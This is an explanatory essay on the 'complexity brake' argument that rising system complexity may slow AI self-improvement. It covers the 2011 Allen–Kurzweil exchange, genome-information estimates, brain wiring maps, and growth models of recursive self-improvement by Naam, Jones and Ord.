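# The complexity brake: whether smarter systems become too complex to keep improving

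## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The complexity brake is an argument about why technological progress, particularly in artificial intelligence (AI), might slow down. According to the argument, each improvement to a sophisticated system requires understanding something more complex than the last one did, so each takes more effort. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves named the argument in 2011, in an essay disputing forecasts that machines would soon surpass all human abilities.

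The argument opposes an older idea, the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is a better designer than its maker. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include loops in which humans still do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Defenders of the complexity brake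 can therefore accept that AI systems help to build their successors while disputing that the process speeds up.

Good (1962) had made an assumption about cost more openly three years earlier. He supposed that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would take only a "further small percentage increase in cost." People could then educate this machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In this account the steps become cheaper where they matter most, whereas the complexity brake predicts that they become more expensive.

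David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as a series of numbered premises and found that it depends almost entirely on one of them, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Steady gains of 10% would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold in forty-nine generations, but if the gains keep halving, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

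Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He suggested that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, and an average person made a very large difference in what each could design. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the proportionality thesis lacks support, not that it is false. To refute the thesis, a critic needs some reason why design should get harder, and the complexity brake offers one.

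### The three premises

Allen and Greaves wrote their argument as continuous prose. Set out in steps, and applied to systems that people or machines keep improving, it has three premises:

1. More capable systems are more complex.
2. The cost of understanding a system rises with its complexity, and rises faster than the ability to understand it.
3. Improving a system requires understanding it.

From these it follows that each improvement costs more, relative to the abilities of whoever makes it, than the improvement before. Progress slows.

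A town's bus timetable shows why the conclusion needs all three. The town has four routes, and a planner wants to shorten people's journeys. In this example, shorter journeys require more routes, and the planner must work out how each new route connects with all the existing ones. This work grows faster than the planner's skill, and no one is willing to change anything without doing it. The tenth route therefore takes more planning than the fifth, and the planner may never be able to add a fortieth.

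If premise 1 is false, the town might give its buses their own lane, which shortens journeys without complicating the timetable. If premise 2 is false, routes still multiply, but the planner might buy software that lists every connection a proposed change would break, so that checking a change takes an afternoon however large the network is. If premise 3 is false, the planner doesn't need to understand the network. She can move one departure by five minutes, count missed connections for a week, keep the change if the count falls, and then try another. The timetable improves even though it has become more complex and nobody understands it any better. Each trial still takes a week, so rejecting premise 3 removes one cause of slowing but doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

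Premise 2 needs its second half because rising difficulty is not enough for the brake when the designer may be improving too. If the planner's skill doubles while the work per route goes up by half, the planner produces routes faster than before. Good's machine is a designer that improves, and a later section uses growth equations to examine whether difficulty or ability grows faster.

Allen and Greaves had a somewhat different case in mind. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that researchers studying natural systems need more specialized knowledge the deeper they go, and that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand "as we learn more". Premise 1 has no part in this version, because the human brain does not grow while neuroscientists study it. All the slowing comes from the difficulty of understanding one fixed object.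 Premise 3 then connects the brain to the computer. In an extract reprinted in the argument map *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves write that without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software" for a singularity.

More recent writers have moved the argument from the brain to AI systems. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the brake to building language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and calls that work "incredibly complex, and only becoming more-so". Here the object does change with every round, and premise 1 has to be true. Lambert accepts that models already help to improve their successors. He names three conditions for an explosion: the loop must be closed, each turn must bring larger gains than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He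 expects friction to undermine all three and progress to be more linear than exponential.

Lambert's friction also includes obstacles other than the complexity brake. He argues that thousands of AI agents working in parallel would repeat one another's ideas. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, in which twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much because of duplication and poor coordination. He also mentions company politics over who gets computing power. Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion includes other obstacles related to the brake. One is the fishing-out effect, in which good ideas become harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones. Another is the bottleneck. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. He also includes physical limits,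 such as the heat that a circuit can withstand.

The brake differs from these because it depends on how well the designer understands the system. A designer who understood a system perfectly would escape the brake, but might still find that few worthwhile improvements remained or that a new chip factory took years to build. The difference also affects what AI could do about the slowing. Thorstad grants that research productivity is falling partly because researchers must keep up with a large stock of knowledge, and that artificial agents excel at this. He argues that the fishing-out effect comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so better researchers cannot eliminate it. If he is right, the complexity brake is among the sceptical arguments that AI has the best chance of weakening, because it depends on the limits of whoever has to understand the system.

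### What "complex" can mean

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on the word "complex", and people use it for at least three quantities that need not rise together.

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts. By this measure, a warehouse of identical bricks is more complex than a watch, which suggests that counting parts is a poor guide to how hard something is to understand.

The number of interactions is often a better guide to complexity than the number of parts. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each part can pair with *n* − 1 others, and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Four bus routes make 6 possible pairs and forty make 780, so ten times as many routes make 130 times as many pairs. This formula is much of the reason the complexity brake seems plausible, but it gives only the maximum number of interacting pairs. Two routes on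 opposite sides of town may never meet, and a designer who keeps parts from affecting one another can add many parts with few interactions.

The remaining quantity is the length of the shortest full description, which computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity. Buses that leave every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight make 109 departures, and one sentence describes them all. If the same number of buses left at irregular times, the description would have to list every departure. Allen and Greaves rely on this sense of complexity when, in the passage Kling reproduces, they contrast a computer's "billions of identical transistors in regular memory arrays" with the brain, where evolution and environment have refined every circuit individually. Doubling the size of a memory chip hardly lengthens its description, but if they are right about brains, doubling the size of a brain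 makes its description much longer.

Even the length of a description is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A page of random digits has no description much shorter than itself, yet it contains nothing to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but nobody has worked out the best play from the opening position. So it matters which quantity someone means when they say a system has become more complex, because a claim about one is weak evidence about the others.

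### Understanding a system and improving it

For the complexity brake argument to work, understanding a system must mean knowing how its parts produce its behaviour well enough to predict what a change will do. Improving a system means producing a version that does better by some measure. People often do one without the other. Meteorologists know a good deal about how hurricanes form but cannot weaken them, and farmers bred heavier sheep and sweeter apples for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was.

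Much of the dispute over the brake concerns how far the farmers' method can go. Good wrote that people could not design the first such machine without learning more about the brain, human thought, or both. He declined to guess about the later machines, which other machines would design. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered the essay within days of its publication. He rejected premise 3 outright, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Chalmers had made the related argument that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so an intelligent mind can arise without a designer who understands it. The example shows that understanding is not strictly necessary, but evolution took so long that the example is weak evidence about how fast progress can be without it.

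Premise 3 also comes in degrees. A mechanic who fits better tyres to a car needs to understand the wheels and whatever touches them, but not the engine. The brake holds only if the amount people must understand to improve a system keeps rising, even if they never have to understand all of it. That amount won't keep rising if the system divides into parts that people can improve separately.

Present-day AI makes the distinction sharper, because its makers do not write most of it. A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero, before passing the total on. A large network has billions of weights, which determine what it does. Engineers do not choose them by hand.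 They usually start with random weights and train the network using a method called gradient descent. A program gives the network an example, such as the opening of a sentence, measures how far its output is from the right answer, such as the next word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network may be able to translate, write software or play chess, and nobody needs to know what any single weight does to get it there.

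Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Chalmers, writing just before the complexity brake was named, listed machine learning of this kind among the routes to human-level AI and doubted that writing the whole program directly would succeed. For a trained network, "the system" in premise 3 can mean either the training program or the weights, which are billions of numbers that no person chose. Engineers understand the training program fairly well because they wrote it, but they understand much less of what the weights compute. The brake therefore depends on how complex the training program and the work around it become if improvement requires understanding only that program, and on the complexity of the weights if it requires understanding them.

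### Three questions for the evidence

The original essay contains almost no measurements. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a step-by-step summary by a research group that studies AI forecasting, makes this its main complaint: from qualitative claims that progress is slow and the distance long, it is hard to tell whether the goal will remain out of reach by a given date. Programmers, chip designers and AI laboratories have records of what their improvements cost, and biologists can measure how evolving populations gain in fitness. Three questions make those cases comparable:

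1. What grew? The answer should name the gain in capability and the kind of complexity that came with it.
2. What did each improvement come to cost, in labour, money, time or computation, for a gain of similar size?
3. What relieved the cost? Someone may have made the system easier to understand, found a way to improve it without understanding it, or simply spent more.

The cost of developing a new drug has risen steeply. Thorstad cites figures showing that the American regulator approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. These figures do not show whether the later drugs were harder to find because their makers had to understand more of human biology, which would be the complexity brake, or because earlier chemists had already found the easy ones.

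## The 2011 exchange between Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, shortly before the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. The singularity is the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and, its proponents believe, the future becomes impossible to predict. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, expected it by 2045. He relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which says that technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his prediction that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

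### Why faster hardware would not be enough

Allen and Greaves' main objection was that running existing programs on faster machines would not be enough. In a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, they argue that a machine with human abilities needs better programs, and that writing those takes a science of cognition. According to AI Impacts, the software might come from scientists learning in detail how the brain works, from engineers copying a brain, or from engineers building something equivalent from scratch.

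Allen and Greaves deny that scientific discovery keeps to a schedule. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes engineering that companies can plan, but neuroscience moves irregularly, they write, and a new theory can force scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled. Their examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after heavy use) and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself). No one could have predicted when either would be discovered from a curve of past discoveries. In their account, the complexity brake delays progress further.

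Allen and Greaves argue that copying a brain would still require understanding how it works. In an extract in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. A brain scan would leave out the same kind of information.

The remaining approach is to build a mind from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the AI programs of the time were brittle, meaning that they worked within a narrow task and failed just outside it. For example, a program could not infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They expected the complexity brake to slow this work too, but they gave less evidence for this than they did for the brain, where neuroscientists find more variety whenever they look more closely. For AI, they mostly cited the field's slow progress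 up to 2011, which could have had many causes.

They closed with a forecast that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

### Kurzweil's reply

The magazine published Kurzweil's answer, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), a week later. Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves appeared not to have read his 2005 book, since they cited only an essay from 2001. He added that he had written the book to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated.

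Allen and Greaves claimed that evolution had refined every circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil's main argument in reply was that this was impossible, because the design of the brain has to fit in a person's DNA, and DNA does not hold enough information to describe each circuit separately.

Kurzweil had been making this calculation for a decade. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome takes up six billion bits, or about 750 million bytes (Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million). Much of it repeats. One sequence, called Alu, recurs hundreds of thousands of times, and a program that stores it once and lists where it recurs needs much less space. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimates that 23 million bytes of useful information remain, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. By 2010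 he was using a figure of 50 million, and in his reply to Allen and Greaves he assigned roughly half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, this is about a million lines of code. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* reports that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

The brain, however, has something like 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among some 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording where every connection leads would take about 460 trillion bytes, roughly nine million times the 50 million bytes of the compressed genome. Evolution therefore cannot have specified each connection separately, and this is true even if the right estimate for the compressed genome is 23 million bytes instead of 50 million.

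Kurzweil explained the gap mainly by repetition. He said that the cerebellum, a region that helps people catch a ball, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. The cortex, which mammals use for abstract thought, repeats a more complicated module about a billion times, by his count. Someone who understood a region's module would understand much of the region.

He also argued that a useful model can leave out most of the biology. Researchers can model a pancreas without simulating every organelle in its cells. The example is sound, but it depends on physiologists already knowing what a pancreas does, such as releasing insulin when blood sugar rises, so they can check a simplified model against that. Nobody has a comparable description of what a patch of cortex does when someone plans a holiday, so it is harder to know which details a model of it can omit. The pancreas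 example weakens premise 2 because it shows that a system can be easier to understand than its number of parts suggests, but it does not show that people can do without understanding.

### What the genome argument establishes

The genome limits only how long a full description of the brain has to be. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the limit is roughly:

*K*(adult brain) ≤ *K*(genome) + *K*(cell machinery) + *K*(experience and chance) + a small constant

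A program that grows a simulated brain from its genome is itself a full description of that brain. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes cover only the genome, but to work, the program must also include the machinery that reads the genome and everything outside the brain that influenced it as it grew.

Two of his critics had already attacked this omission in 2010. The biologist PZ Myers objected that the brain's design cannot simply be read off the genome, because the brain develops through complicated interactions between proteins. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do that, and that the genome still limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), replied that there is no brain prior to such interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself,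 depth perception needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also doubted that describing one module would describe a billion copies of it, because each copy connects differently to the rest of the brain and the body.

Novella is right that the genome alone does not limit the complexity of an adult brain, but this matters less for building a brain than it may seem. Parents do not design the light that reaches a baby's eyes or work out which sentences will organize its language areas. If a short program could grow a mind from ordinary experience, engineers would need to supply that experience but would not need to understand every way it shaped the mind. Kurzweil made a similar point in 2011, noting that AI systems also gain information by learning.

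A more serious problem is that a short description, such as the rules of chess, can produce something very hard to understand. An even shorter example is Rule 30, named by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. It starts with a row of cells, each black or white, and makes a new row beneath it in which the colour of each cell depends on the cell above and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so eight bits are enough to state the rule. From a single black cell, it produces a pattern so irregular that nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting the central column. To find the colour of the millionth cell in that column, people run the rule for a million steps. If eight bits can specify a pattern this hard to predict, 50 million bytes can specify a brain that nobody understands.

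A short program can also be hard to find. A twenty-character password is only twenty bytes long, but someone who doesn't know it may never guess it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human genome, starting from animals that already had nervous systems.

Kurzweil's argument refutes the claim that evolution separately refined every circuit, but not the claim that the brain is getting harder to understand. It also suggests a way around that difficulty that depends little on understanding brains. In the Edge piece, he describes the genome as specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organize themselves. An engineer following that example would write the process and let it produce the complexity, much as AI developers now write a training program that sets the weights.

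### Other replies

Before Kurzweil replied, Cannon published an argument that brain scanning could make it unnecessary to understand the brain. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this and answered that a scan must capture how the brain functions as well as its state at one moment. Cannon agreed but saw no reason for scanners to improve only in spatial detail. He pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as parts of the brain become active. This is weak support because each point in such an image usually averages over many thousands of neurons. His larger claim was that a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would think, whether or not anyone knew how, unless there was "something magical about carbon".

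The economist Robin Hanson also responded and found faults in Allen's reasoning, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. The commenter objected that Allen treated replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite for a singularity, and suspected that by the time a program could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would not be far off.

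Kling later wrote about the essay and extended the brake to cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a new theory sometimes makes the world simpler, as Newton's did. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both readers have a point, but about different tasks. Newton left physicists with harder questions, but engineers can use his equations to put a satellite into orbit and ignore most of what came later. The brake could therefore slow people trying to complete a science much more than people trying to build something with it.

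### Brain wiring maps since 2011

Neuroscience has since come close to testing Allen and Greaves' comparison with a bird. Researchers can now slice brain tissue very thinly, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for.

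Researchers have now made several maps on that scale or larger. In 2024 one team mapped about a cubic millimetre of human brain, with roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. That October the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with nearly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The MICrONS project followed in April 2025 with a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. An institute founded by Paul Allen was one of the project's leading partners.

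Collecting the data is difficult mainly because of its scale. The human sample, about a millionth of a brain, filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), so a whole human brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Providing that much storage would be daunting, but it would not require understanding the brain.

Explaining what the maps mean has gone more slowly, much as Allen and Greaves expected. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it gives only indirect evidence of how strongly they affect one another. It also leaves out most of the effects of hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons respond, and it cannot show how connections will change as an animal learns. Since 1986, biologists have had a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they still cannot predict the worm's behaviour in general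 from the map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a simulated human brain is still "likely a few decades away". The researchers want a model that behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons, a stricter goal than imitating its behaviour.

Some of the results fit Cannon's view better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to simulate the insect's brain, giving every neuron the same simple electrical rule. The simulation correctly predicted neurons that help the fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. The wiring and a crude rule were enough to reproduce part of a behaviour, without a theory of how the whole brain works. Feeding is far simpler than human cognition, but if Allen and Greaves had been entirely right, the map could not have predicted even part of this behaviour, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy could not predict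 its flight.

The fly map also bears on the dispute about repetition. Researchers sorted its neurons into more than 8,000 types, about half of them new to science. Each type has around sixteen neurons on average, which is far less repetition than Kurzweil's four types repeated ten billion times. The closer look did find more variation, but a catalogue of 8,000 types is still much shorter than a description of each of the 140,000 neurons. A mammal's brain has far more neurons and probably more repetition, so the fly map doesn't show how repetitive a human cortex is.

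### AI progress that owed little to brain science

AI researchers did not wait for the maps. Speech recognition is a useful example because Novella had used it in 2010 to make an argument very like the complexity brake. He wrote that some problems become exponentially harder as researchers pursue small gains, so each further 1% might be ten times as hard as the last. The genome project had avoided this because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first, but he thought speech recognition was already seeing diminishing returns in accuracy.

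The field then switched to deep neural networks, which have many layers. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that one of these networks made about a third fewer errors than an older system when transcribing telephone conversations. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported matching professional transcribers on a standard test. Neither team first had to discover how the brain recognizes words. Novella was right that progress had slowed, but the slowdown was partly due to the methods used at the time.

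Language models later came to make inferences like the one about the tightrope walker routinely, and to do much harder things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents working together.

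This work drew partly on neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified model of a real one, and the designers of early image-recognition networks borrowed ideas from studies of the visual cortex in cats. But those ideas were already decades old in 2011. The improvements after that came mostly from more data, faster chips and better training methods, none of which required the deep account of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

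Allen and Greaves's forecast for the end of the century is still unsettled, since a very capable language model is not yet a singularity. But the evidence counts heavily against their claim that the complexity brake on neuroscience would hold back AI. Defending the essay now requires arguing that the remaining steps need a kind of understanding that the steps since 2011 did not.

### A related argument from 2026

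The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a similar argument. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the machinery through which they learn, but he doubts that they can sustain an accelerating process without people. He compares the problem to attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals, where after seventy years, he writes, "the more scientists dig into the problem, the more complexity they discover". Allen and Greaves had made the same point about the brain.

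Klainerman adds a reason why progress on the parts may not produce a working whole. A reaction that works alone in a laboratory may fail when chemists introduce the other compounds that a cell needs. He cites an experiment on making lipids, the molecules that form cell membranes, in which adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield. By analogy, engineers might automate many pieces of AI research and still find that the pieces do not sustain one another.

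Chemists trying to create life have no working cell of their own making to improve, which weakens the analogy. AI developers already have working systems that they can change and test, so they can keep a partial success and build on it. Klainerman's stronger objection is about the objectives that people supply for training and testing AI systems, such as predicting the next word or making a program run faster. He asks what objective would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and leaves the answer to those who predict an intelligence explosion.

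## Whether design difficulty grows faster than the designer's intelligence

The complexity brake works only if design difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability. Allen, Greaves and Klainerman describe the difficulty but do not compare the two rates. Other writers have tried to compare them, some with simple formulas and some with records of how much research each gain in software has taken.

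### Naam's model

The simplest formula comes from Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Naam, a science-fiction writer, disputes the kind of intelligence explosion in which each generation of AI takes less time to build than the one before. He argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In chemistry, the computing needed for even the fastest approximate simulations grows with the square of the problem's size. He supposes that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows in a similar way, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design.

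Intelligence in this model means the ability to do AI research. Suppose a human team has an intelligence of 1 and builds an AI system with an intelligence of 2. The job took 2² = 4 units of effort, so a designer supplies 4 units for each unit of its own intelligence. If *I* is the designer's intelligence and *I*′ is that of the system it builds, then:

*I*′² = 4*I*, so *I*′ = 2√*I*

The system with an intelligence of 2 builds one with 2.83, a gain of about 40%. That one builds a system with 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking as intelligence approaches 4, where a designer can only build its equal. That limit is double the first AI system's intelligence, and Naam concludes that there is no takeoff.

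In the first version of his essay, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the first AI system could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Leaving the 4 out of the formula reproduces this figure, because √2 is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But without the 4, a team with an intelligence of 1 could never have built a system with an intelligence of 2. The updated essay replaces the 70% with the 40% gain.

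The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty rises as *I*^*p* and the human team still builds a system with an intelligence of 2, the ceiling is 2^(*p*/(*p* − 1)). It is 8 when *p* is 1.5, 64 when *p* is 1.2 and 2,048 when *p* is 1.1. Naam accepts that a takeoff could happen if difficulty rose almost linearly with intelligence, but nobody knows the actual exponent.

### Why the model has a ceiling

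The model's ceiling depends both on squared difficulty and on the assumption that each generation gets one fixed round of work and starts from nothing. A designer with an intelligence of 4 has 16 units of effort and needs all of them to build another system with an intelligence of 4. It has no second round in which to improve that system, and it cannot build on its predecessors' work.

Suppose instead that designers build on what earlier ones did. The calculation that follows is new and appears in neither Naam's essay nor Branwen's. Reaching intelligence *I* still takes a total effort of *I*^*p*, but every generation now adds to that total, at a rate *kI*, where *k* is a constant:

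d(*I*^*p*)/d*t* = *kI*

By the chain rule, the left side equals *pI*^(*p* − 1) × d*I*/d*t*. Dividing both sides by *pI*^(*p* − 1) gives the growth of intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = (*k*/*p*) *I*^(2 − *p*)

When *p* is 1, intelligence grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. When *p* is 2, *I* drops out of the right side and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Above 2 the yearly gains shrink (with cubed difficulty, intelligence grows as the square root of time), but they never add up to a ceiling. The difference shows within a few generations, even with squared difficulty and one round of work each:

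| Generation | Each starts from nothing | Effort accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI system | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 |

AI development has elements of both. Developers keep their code, data and methods from one model to the next, so most of the design work accumulates. But they usually train each large new model from scratch, so they have to repeat much of the computation. If effort can accumulate, Naam's ceiling disappears, but part of his conclusion still holds because linear growth is not an explosion.

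Branwen objects that Naam's model holds the designer's resources fixed, while an AI system that does valuable work can earn or attract more computers. Branwen also points out that mathematical results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people often don't need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, the known exact methods can take exponentially longer as cities are added. People have nevertheless found the best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the best. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a hard problem, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of most known proteins without solving the physics exactly.

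These examples are good evidence that a problem's worst case is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a useful solution. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because they do not show how much more effort each improvement takes than the one before.

### The growth equation

Economists have a more flexible way to write the same race. Ord and others adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

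d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

For AI, *A* is usually software efficiency, meaning how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* represents the stepping-on-toes effect. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* represents the fishing-out effect. The larger *β* is, the more labour each further doubling of efficiency takes.

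If AI systems do all the research, the labour they supply is the computing power that runs them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Growth is exponential when the exponent on *A* is 1, so with computing power held constant, it is faster than exponential only if *λ* exceeds *β*. If *λ* is less than *β*, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the research labour that those improvements add. The calculation with accumulating effort is the special case in which *λ* is 1 and *β* equals *p*, so squared difficulty corresponds to a *β* of 2.

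The meaning of *r* varies between papers on this subject. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, uses it for the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both versions pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but elsewhere they usually differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and Epoch AI's is 2.

The equation only loosely captures the complexity brake. It uses a single number, *β*, for everything that makes improvements harder to find, so a high value could mean that the software had become too complicated to understand or that researchers had used up the easy ideas. It also models growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. Leaving out intelligence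 matters for the brake because a thousand copies of a designer who cannot understand a system may not understand it either.

Holding *C* constant is a further simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also includes the money AI earns, which can pay for more chips and data. If AI earns enough, growth can accelerate even where better software alone would not sustain it.

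### How long each round takes

If *λ* exceeds *β*, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date in Jones's equation. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, and someone has to train that successor before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Under his theorem, efficiency or intelligence reaches infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that meets both conditions, AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every round of improvement took at least a week, only about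 208 rounds would fit into four years, and the total gain would be finite no matter how large each round's gain was.

Ord thinks a minimum of this sort is very likely. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. On this account, progress speeds up while the rounds get shorter, then continues at a fast exponential rate and eventually levels off. Even without further acceleration, AI research running at ten times its old pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

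Ord suggests that a system's progress might level off because the system is straining under its own size or complexity, well before it reaches the best possible design. Jones's equation cannot represent this, because its diminishing returns slow growth without ever stopping it. To model a complete stop, the equation would need another term, small at first, that grew until it cancelled the gains. Nobody has measured such a term for AI, so the data are evidence about whether improvement slows, but they do not settle whether complexity could end it.

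### Science, hominid brains and chess

Before anyone had estimates for AI, writers looked for other processes that use their own results to improve. Naam chose Intel, which uses its processors to design better ones. The time between doublings stayed roughly constant, so this loop produced impressive growth but no takeoff. Chip companies needed more and more researchers to keep that pace, which supports the idea of a complexity brake. But people did most of the designing, and faster chips did not make them smarter, so Intel is a poor guide to a loop in which the designers themselves improve.

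François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though science improves its own instruments and methods and the effort put into it had grown exponentially. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in a series of blog posts in 2018 that the ratings of chess programs had also risen roughly linearly for decades, while computing power had grown exponentially.

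If research effort grows exponentially, Jones's equation has *A* growing exponentially too, at *λ*/*β* times the rate of the effort, so linear progress is surprising. It would mean either that difficulty rises more steeply than the equation allows or that the scale of measurement hides exponential growth. In chess, the scale is at least part of the explanation. Ord explains that Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithms of the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite and a lead of 800 points makes it a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Measuring chess programs by the odds and calling their progress exponential would be just as arbitrary as calling it linear. Neither scale measures how much a better program helps people to write the next one, which is what the loop depends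 on.

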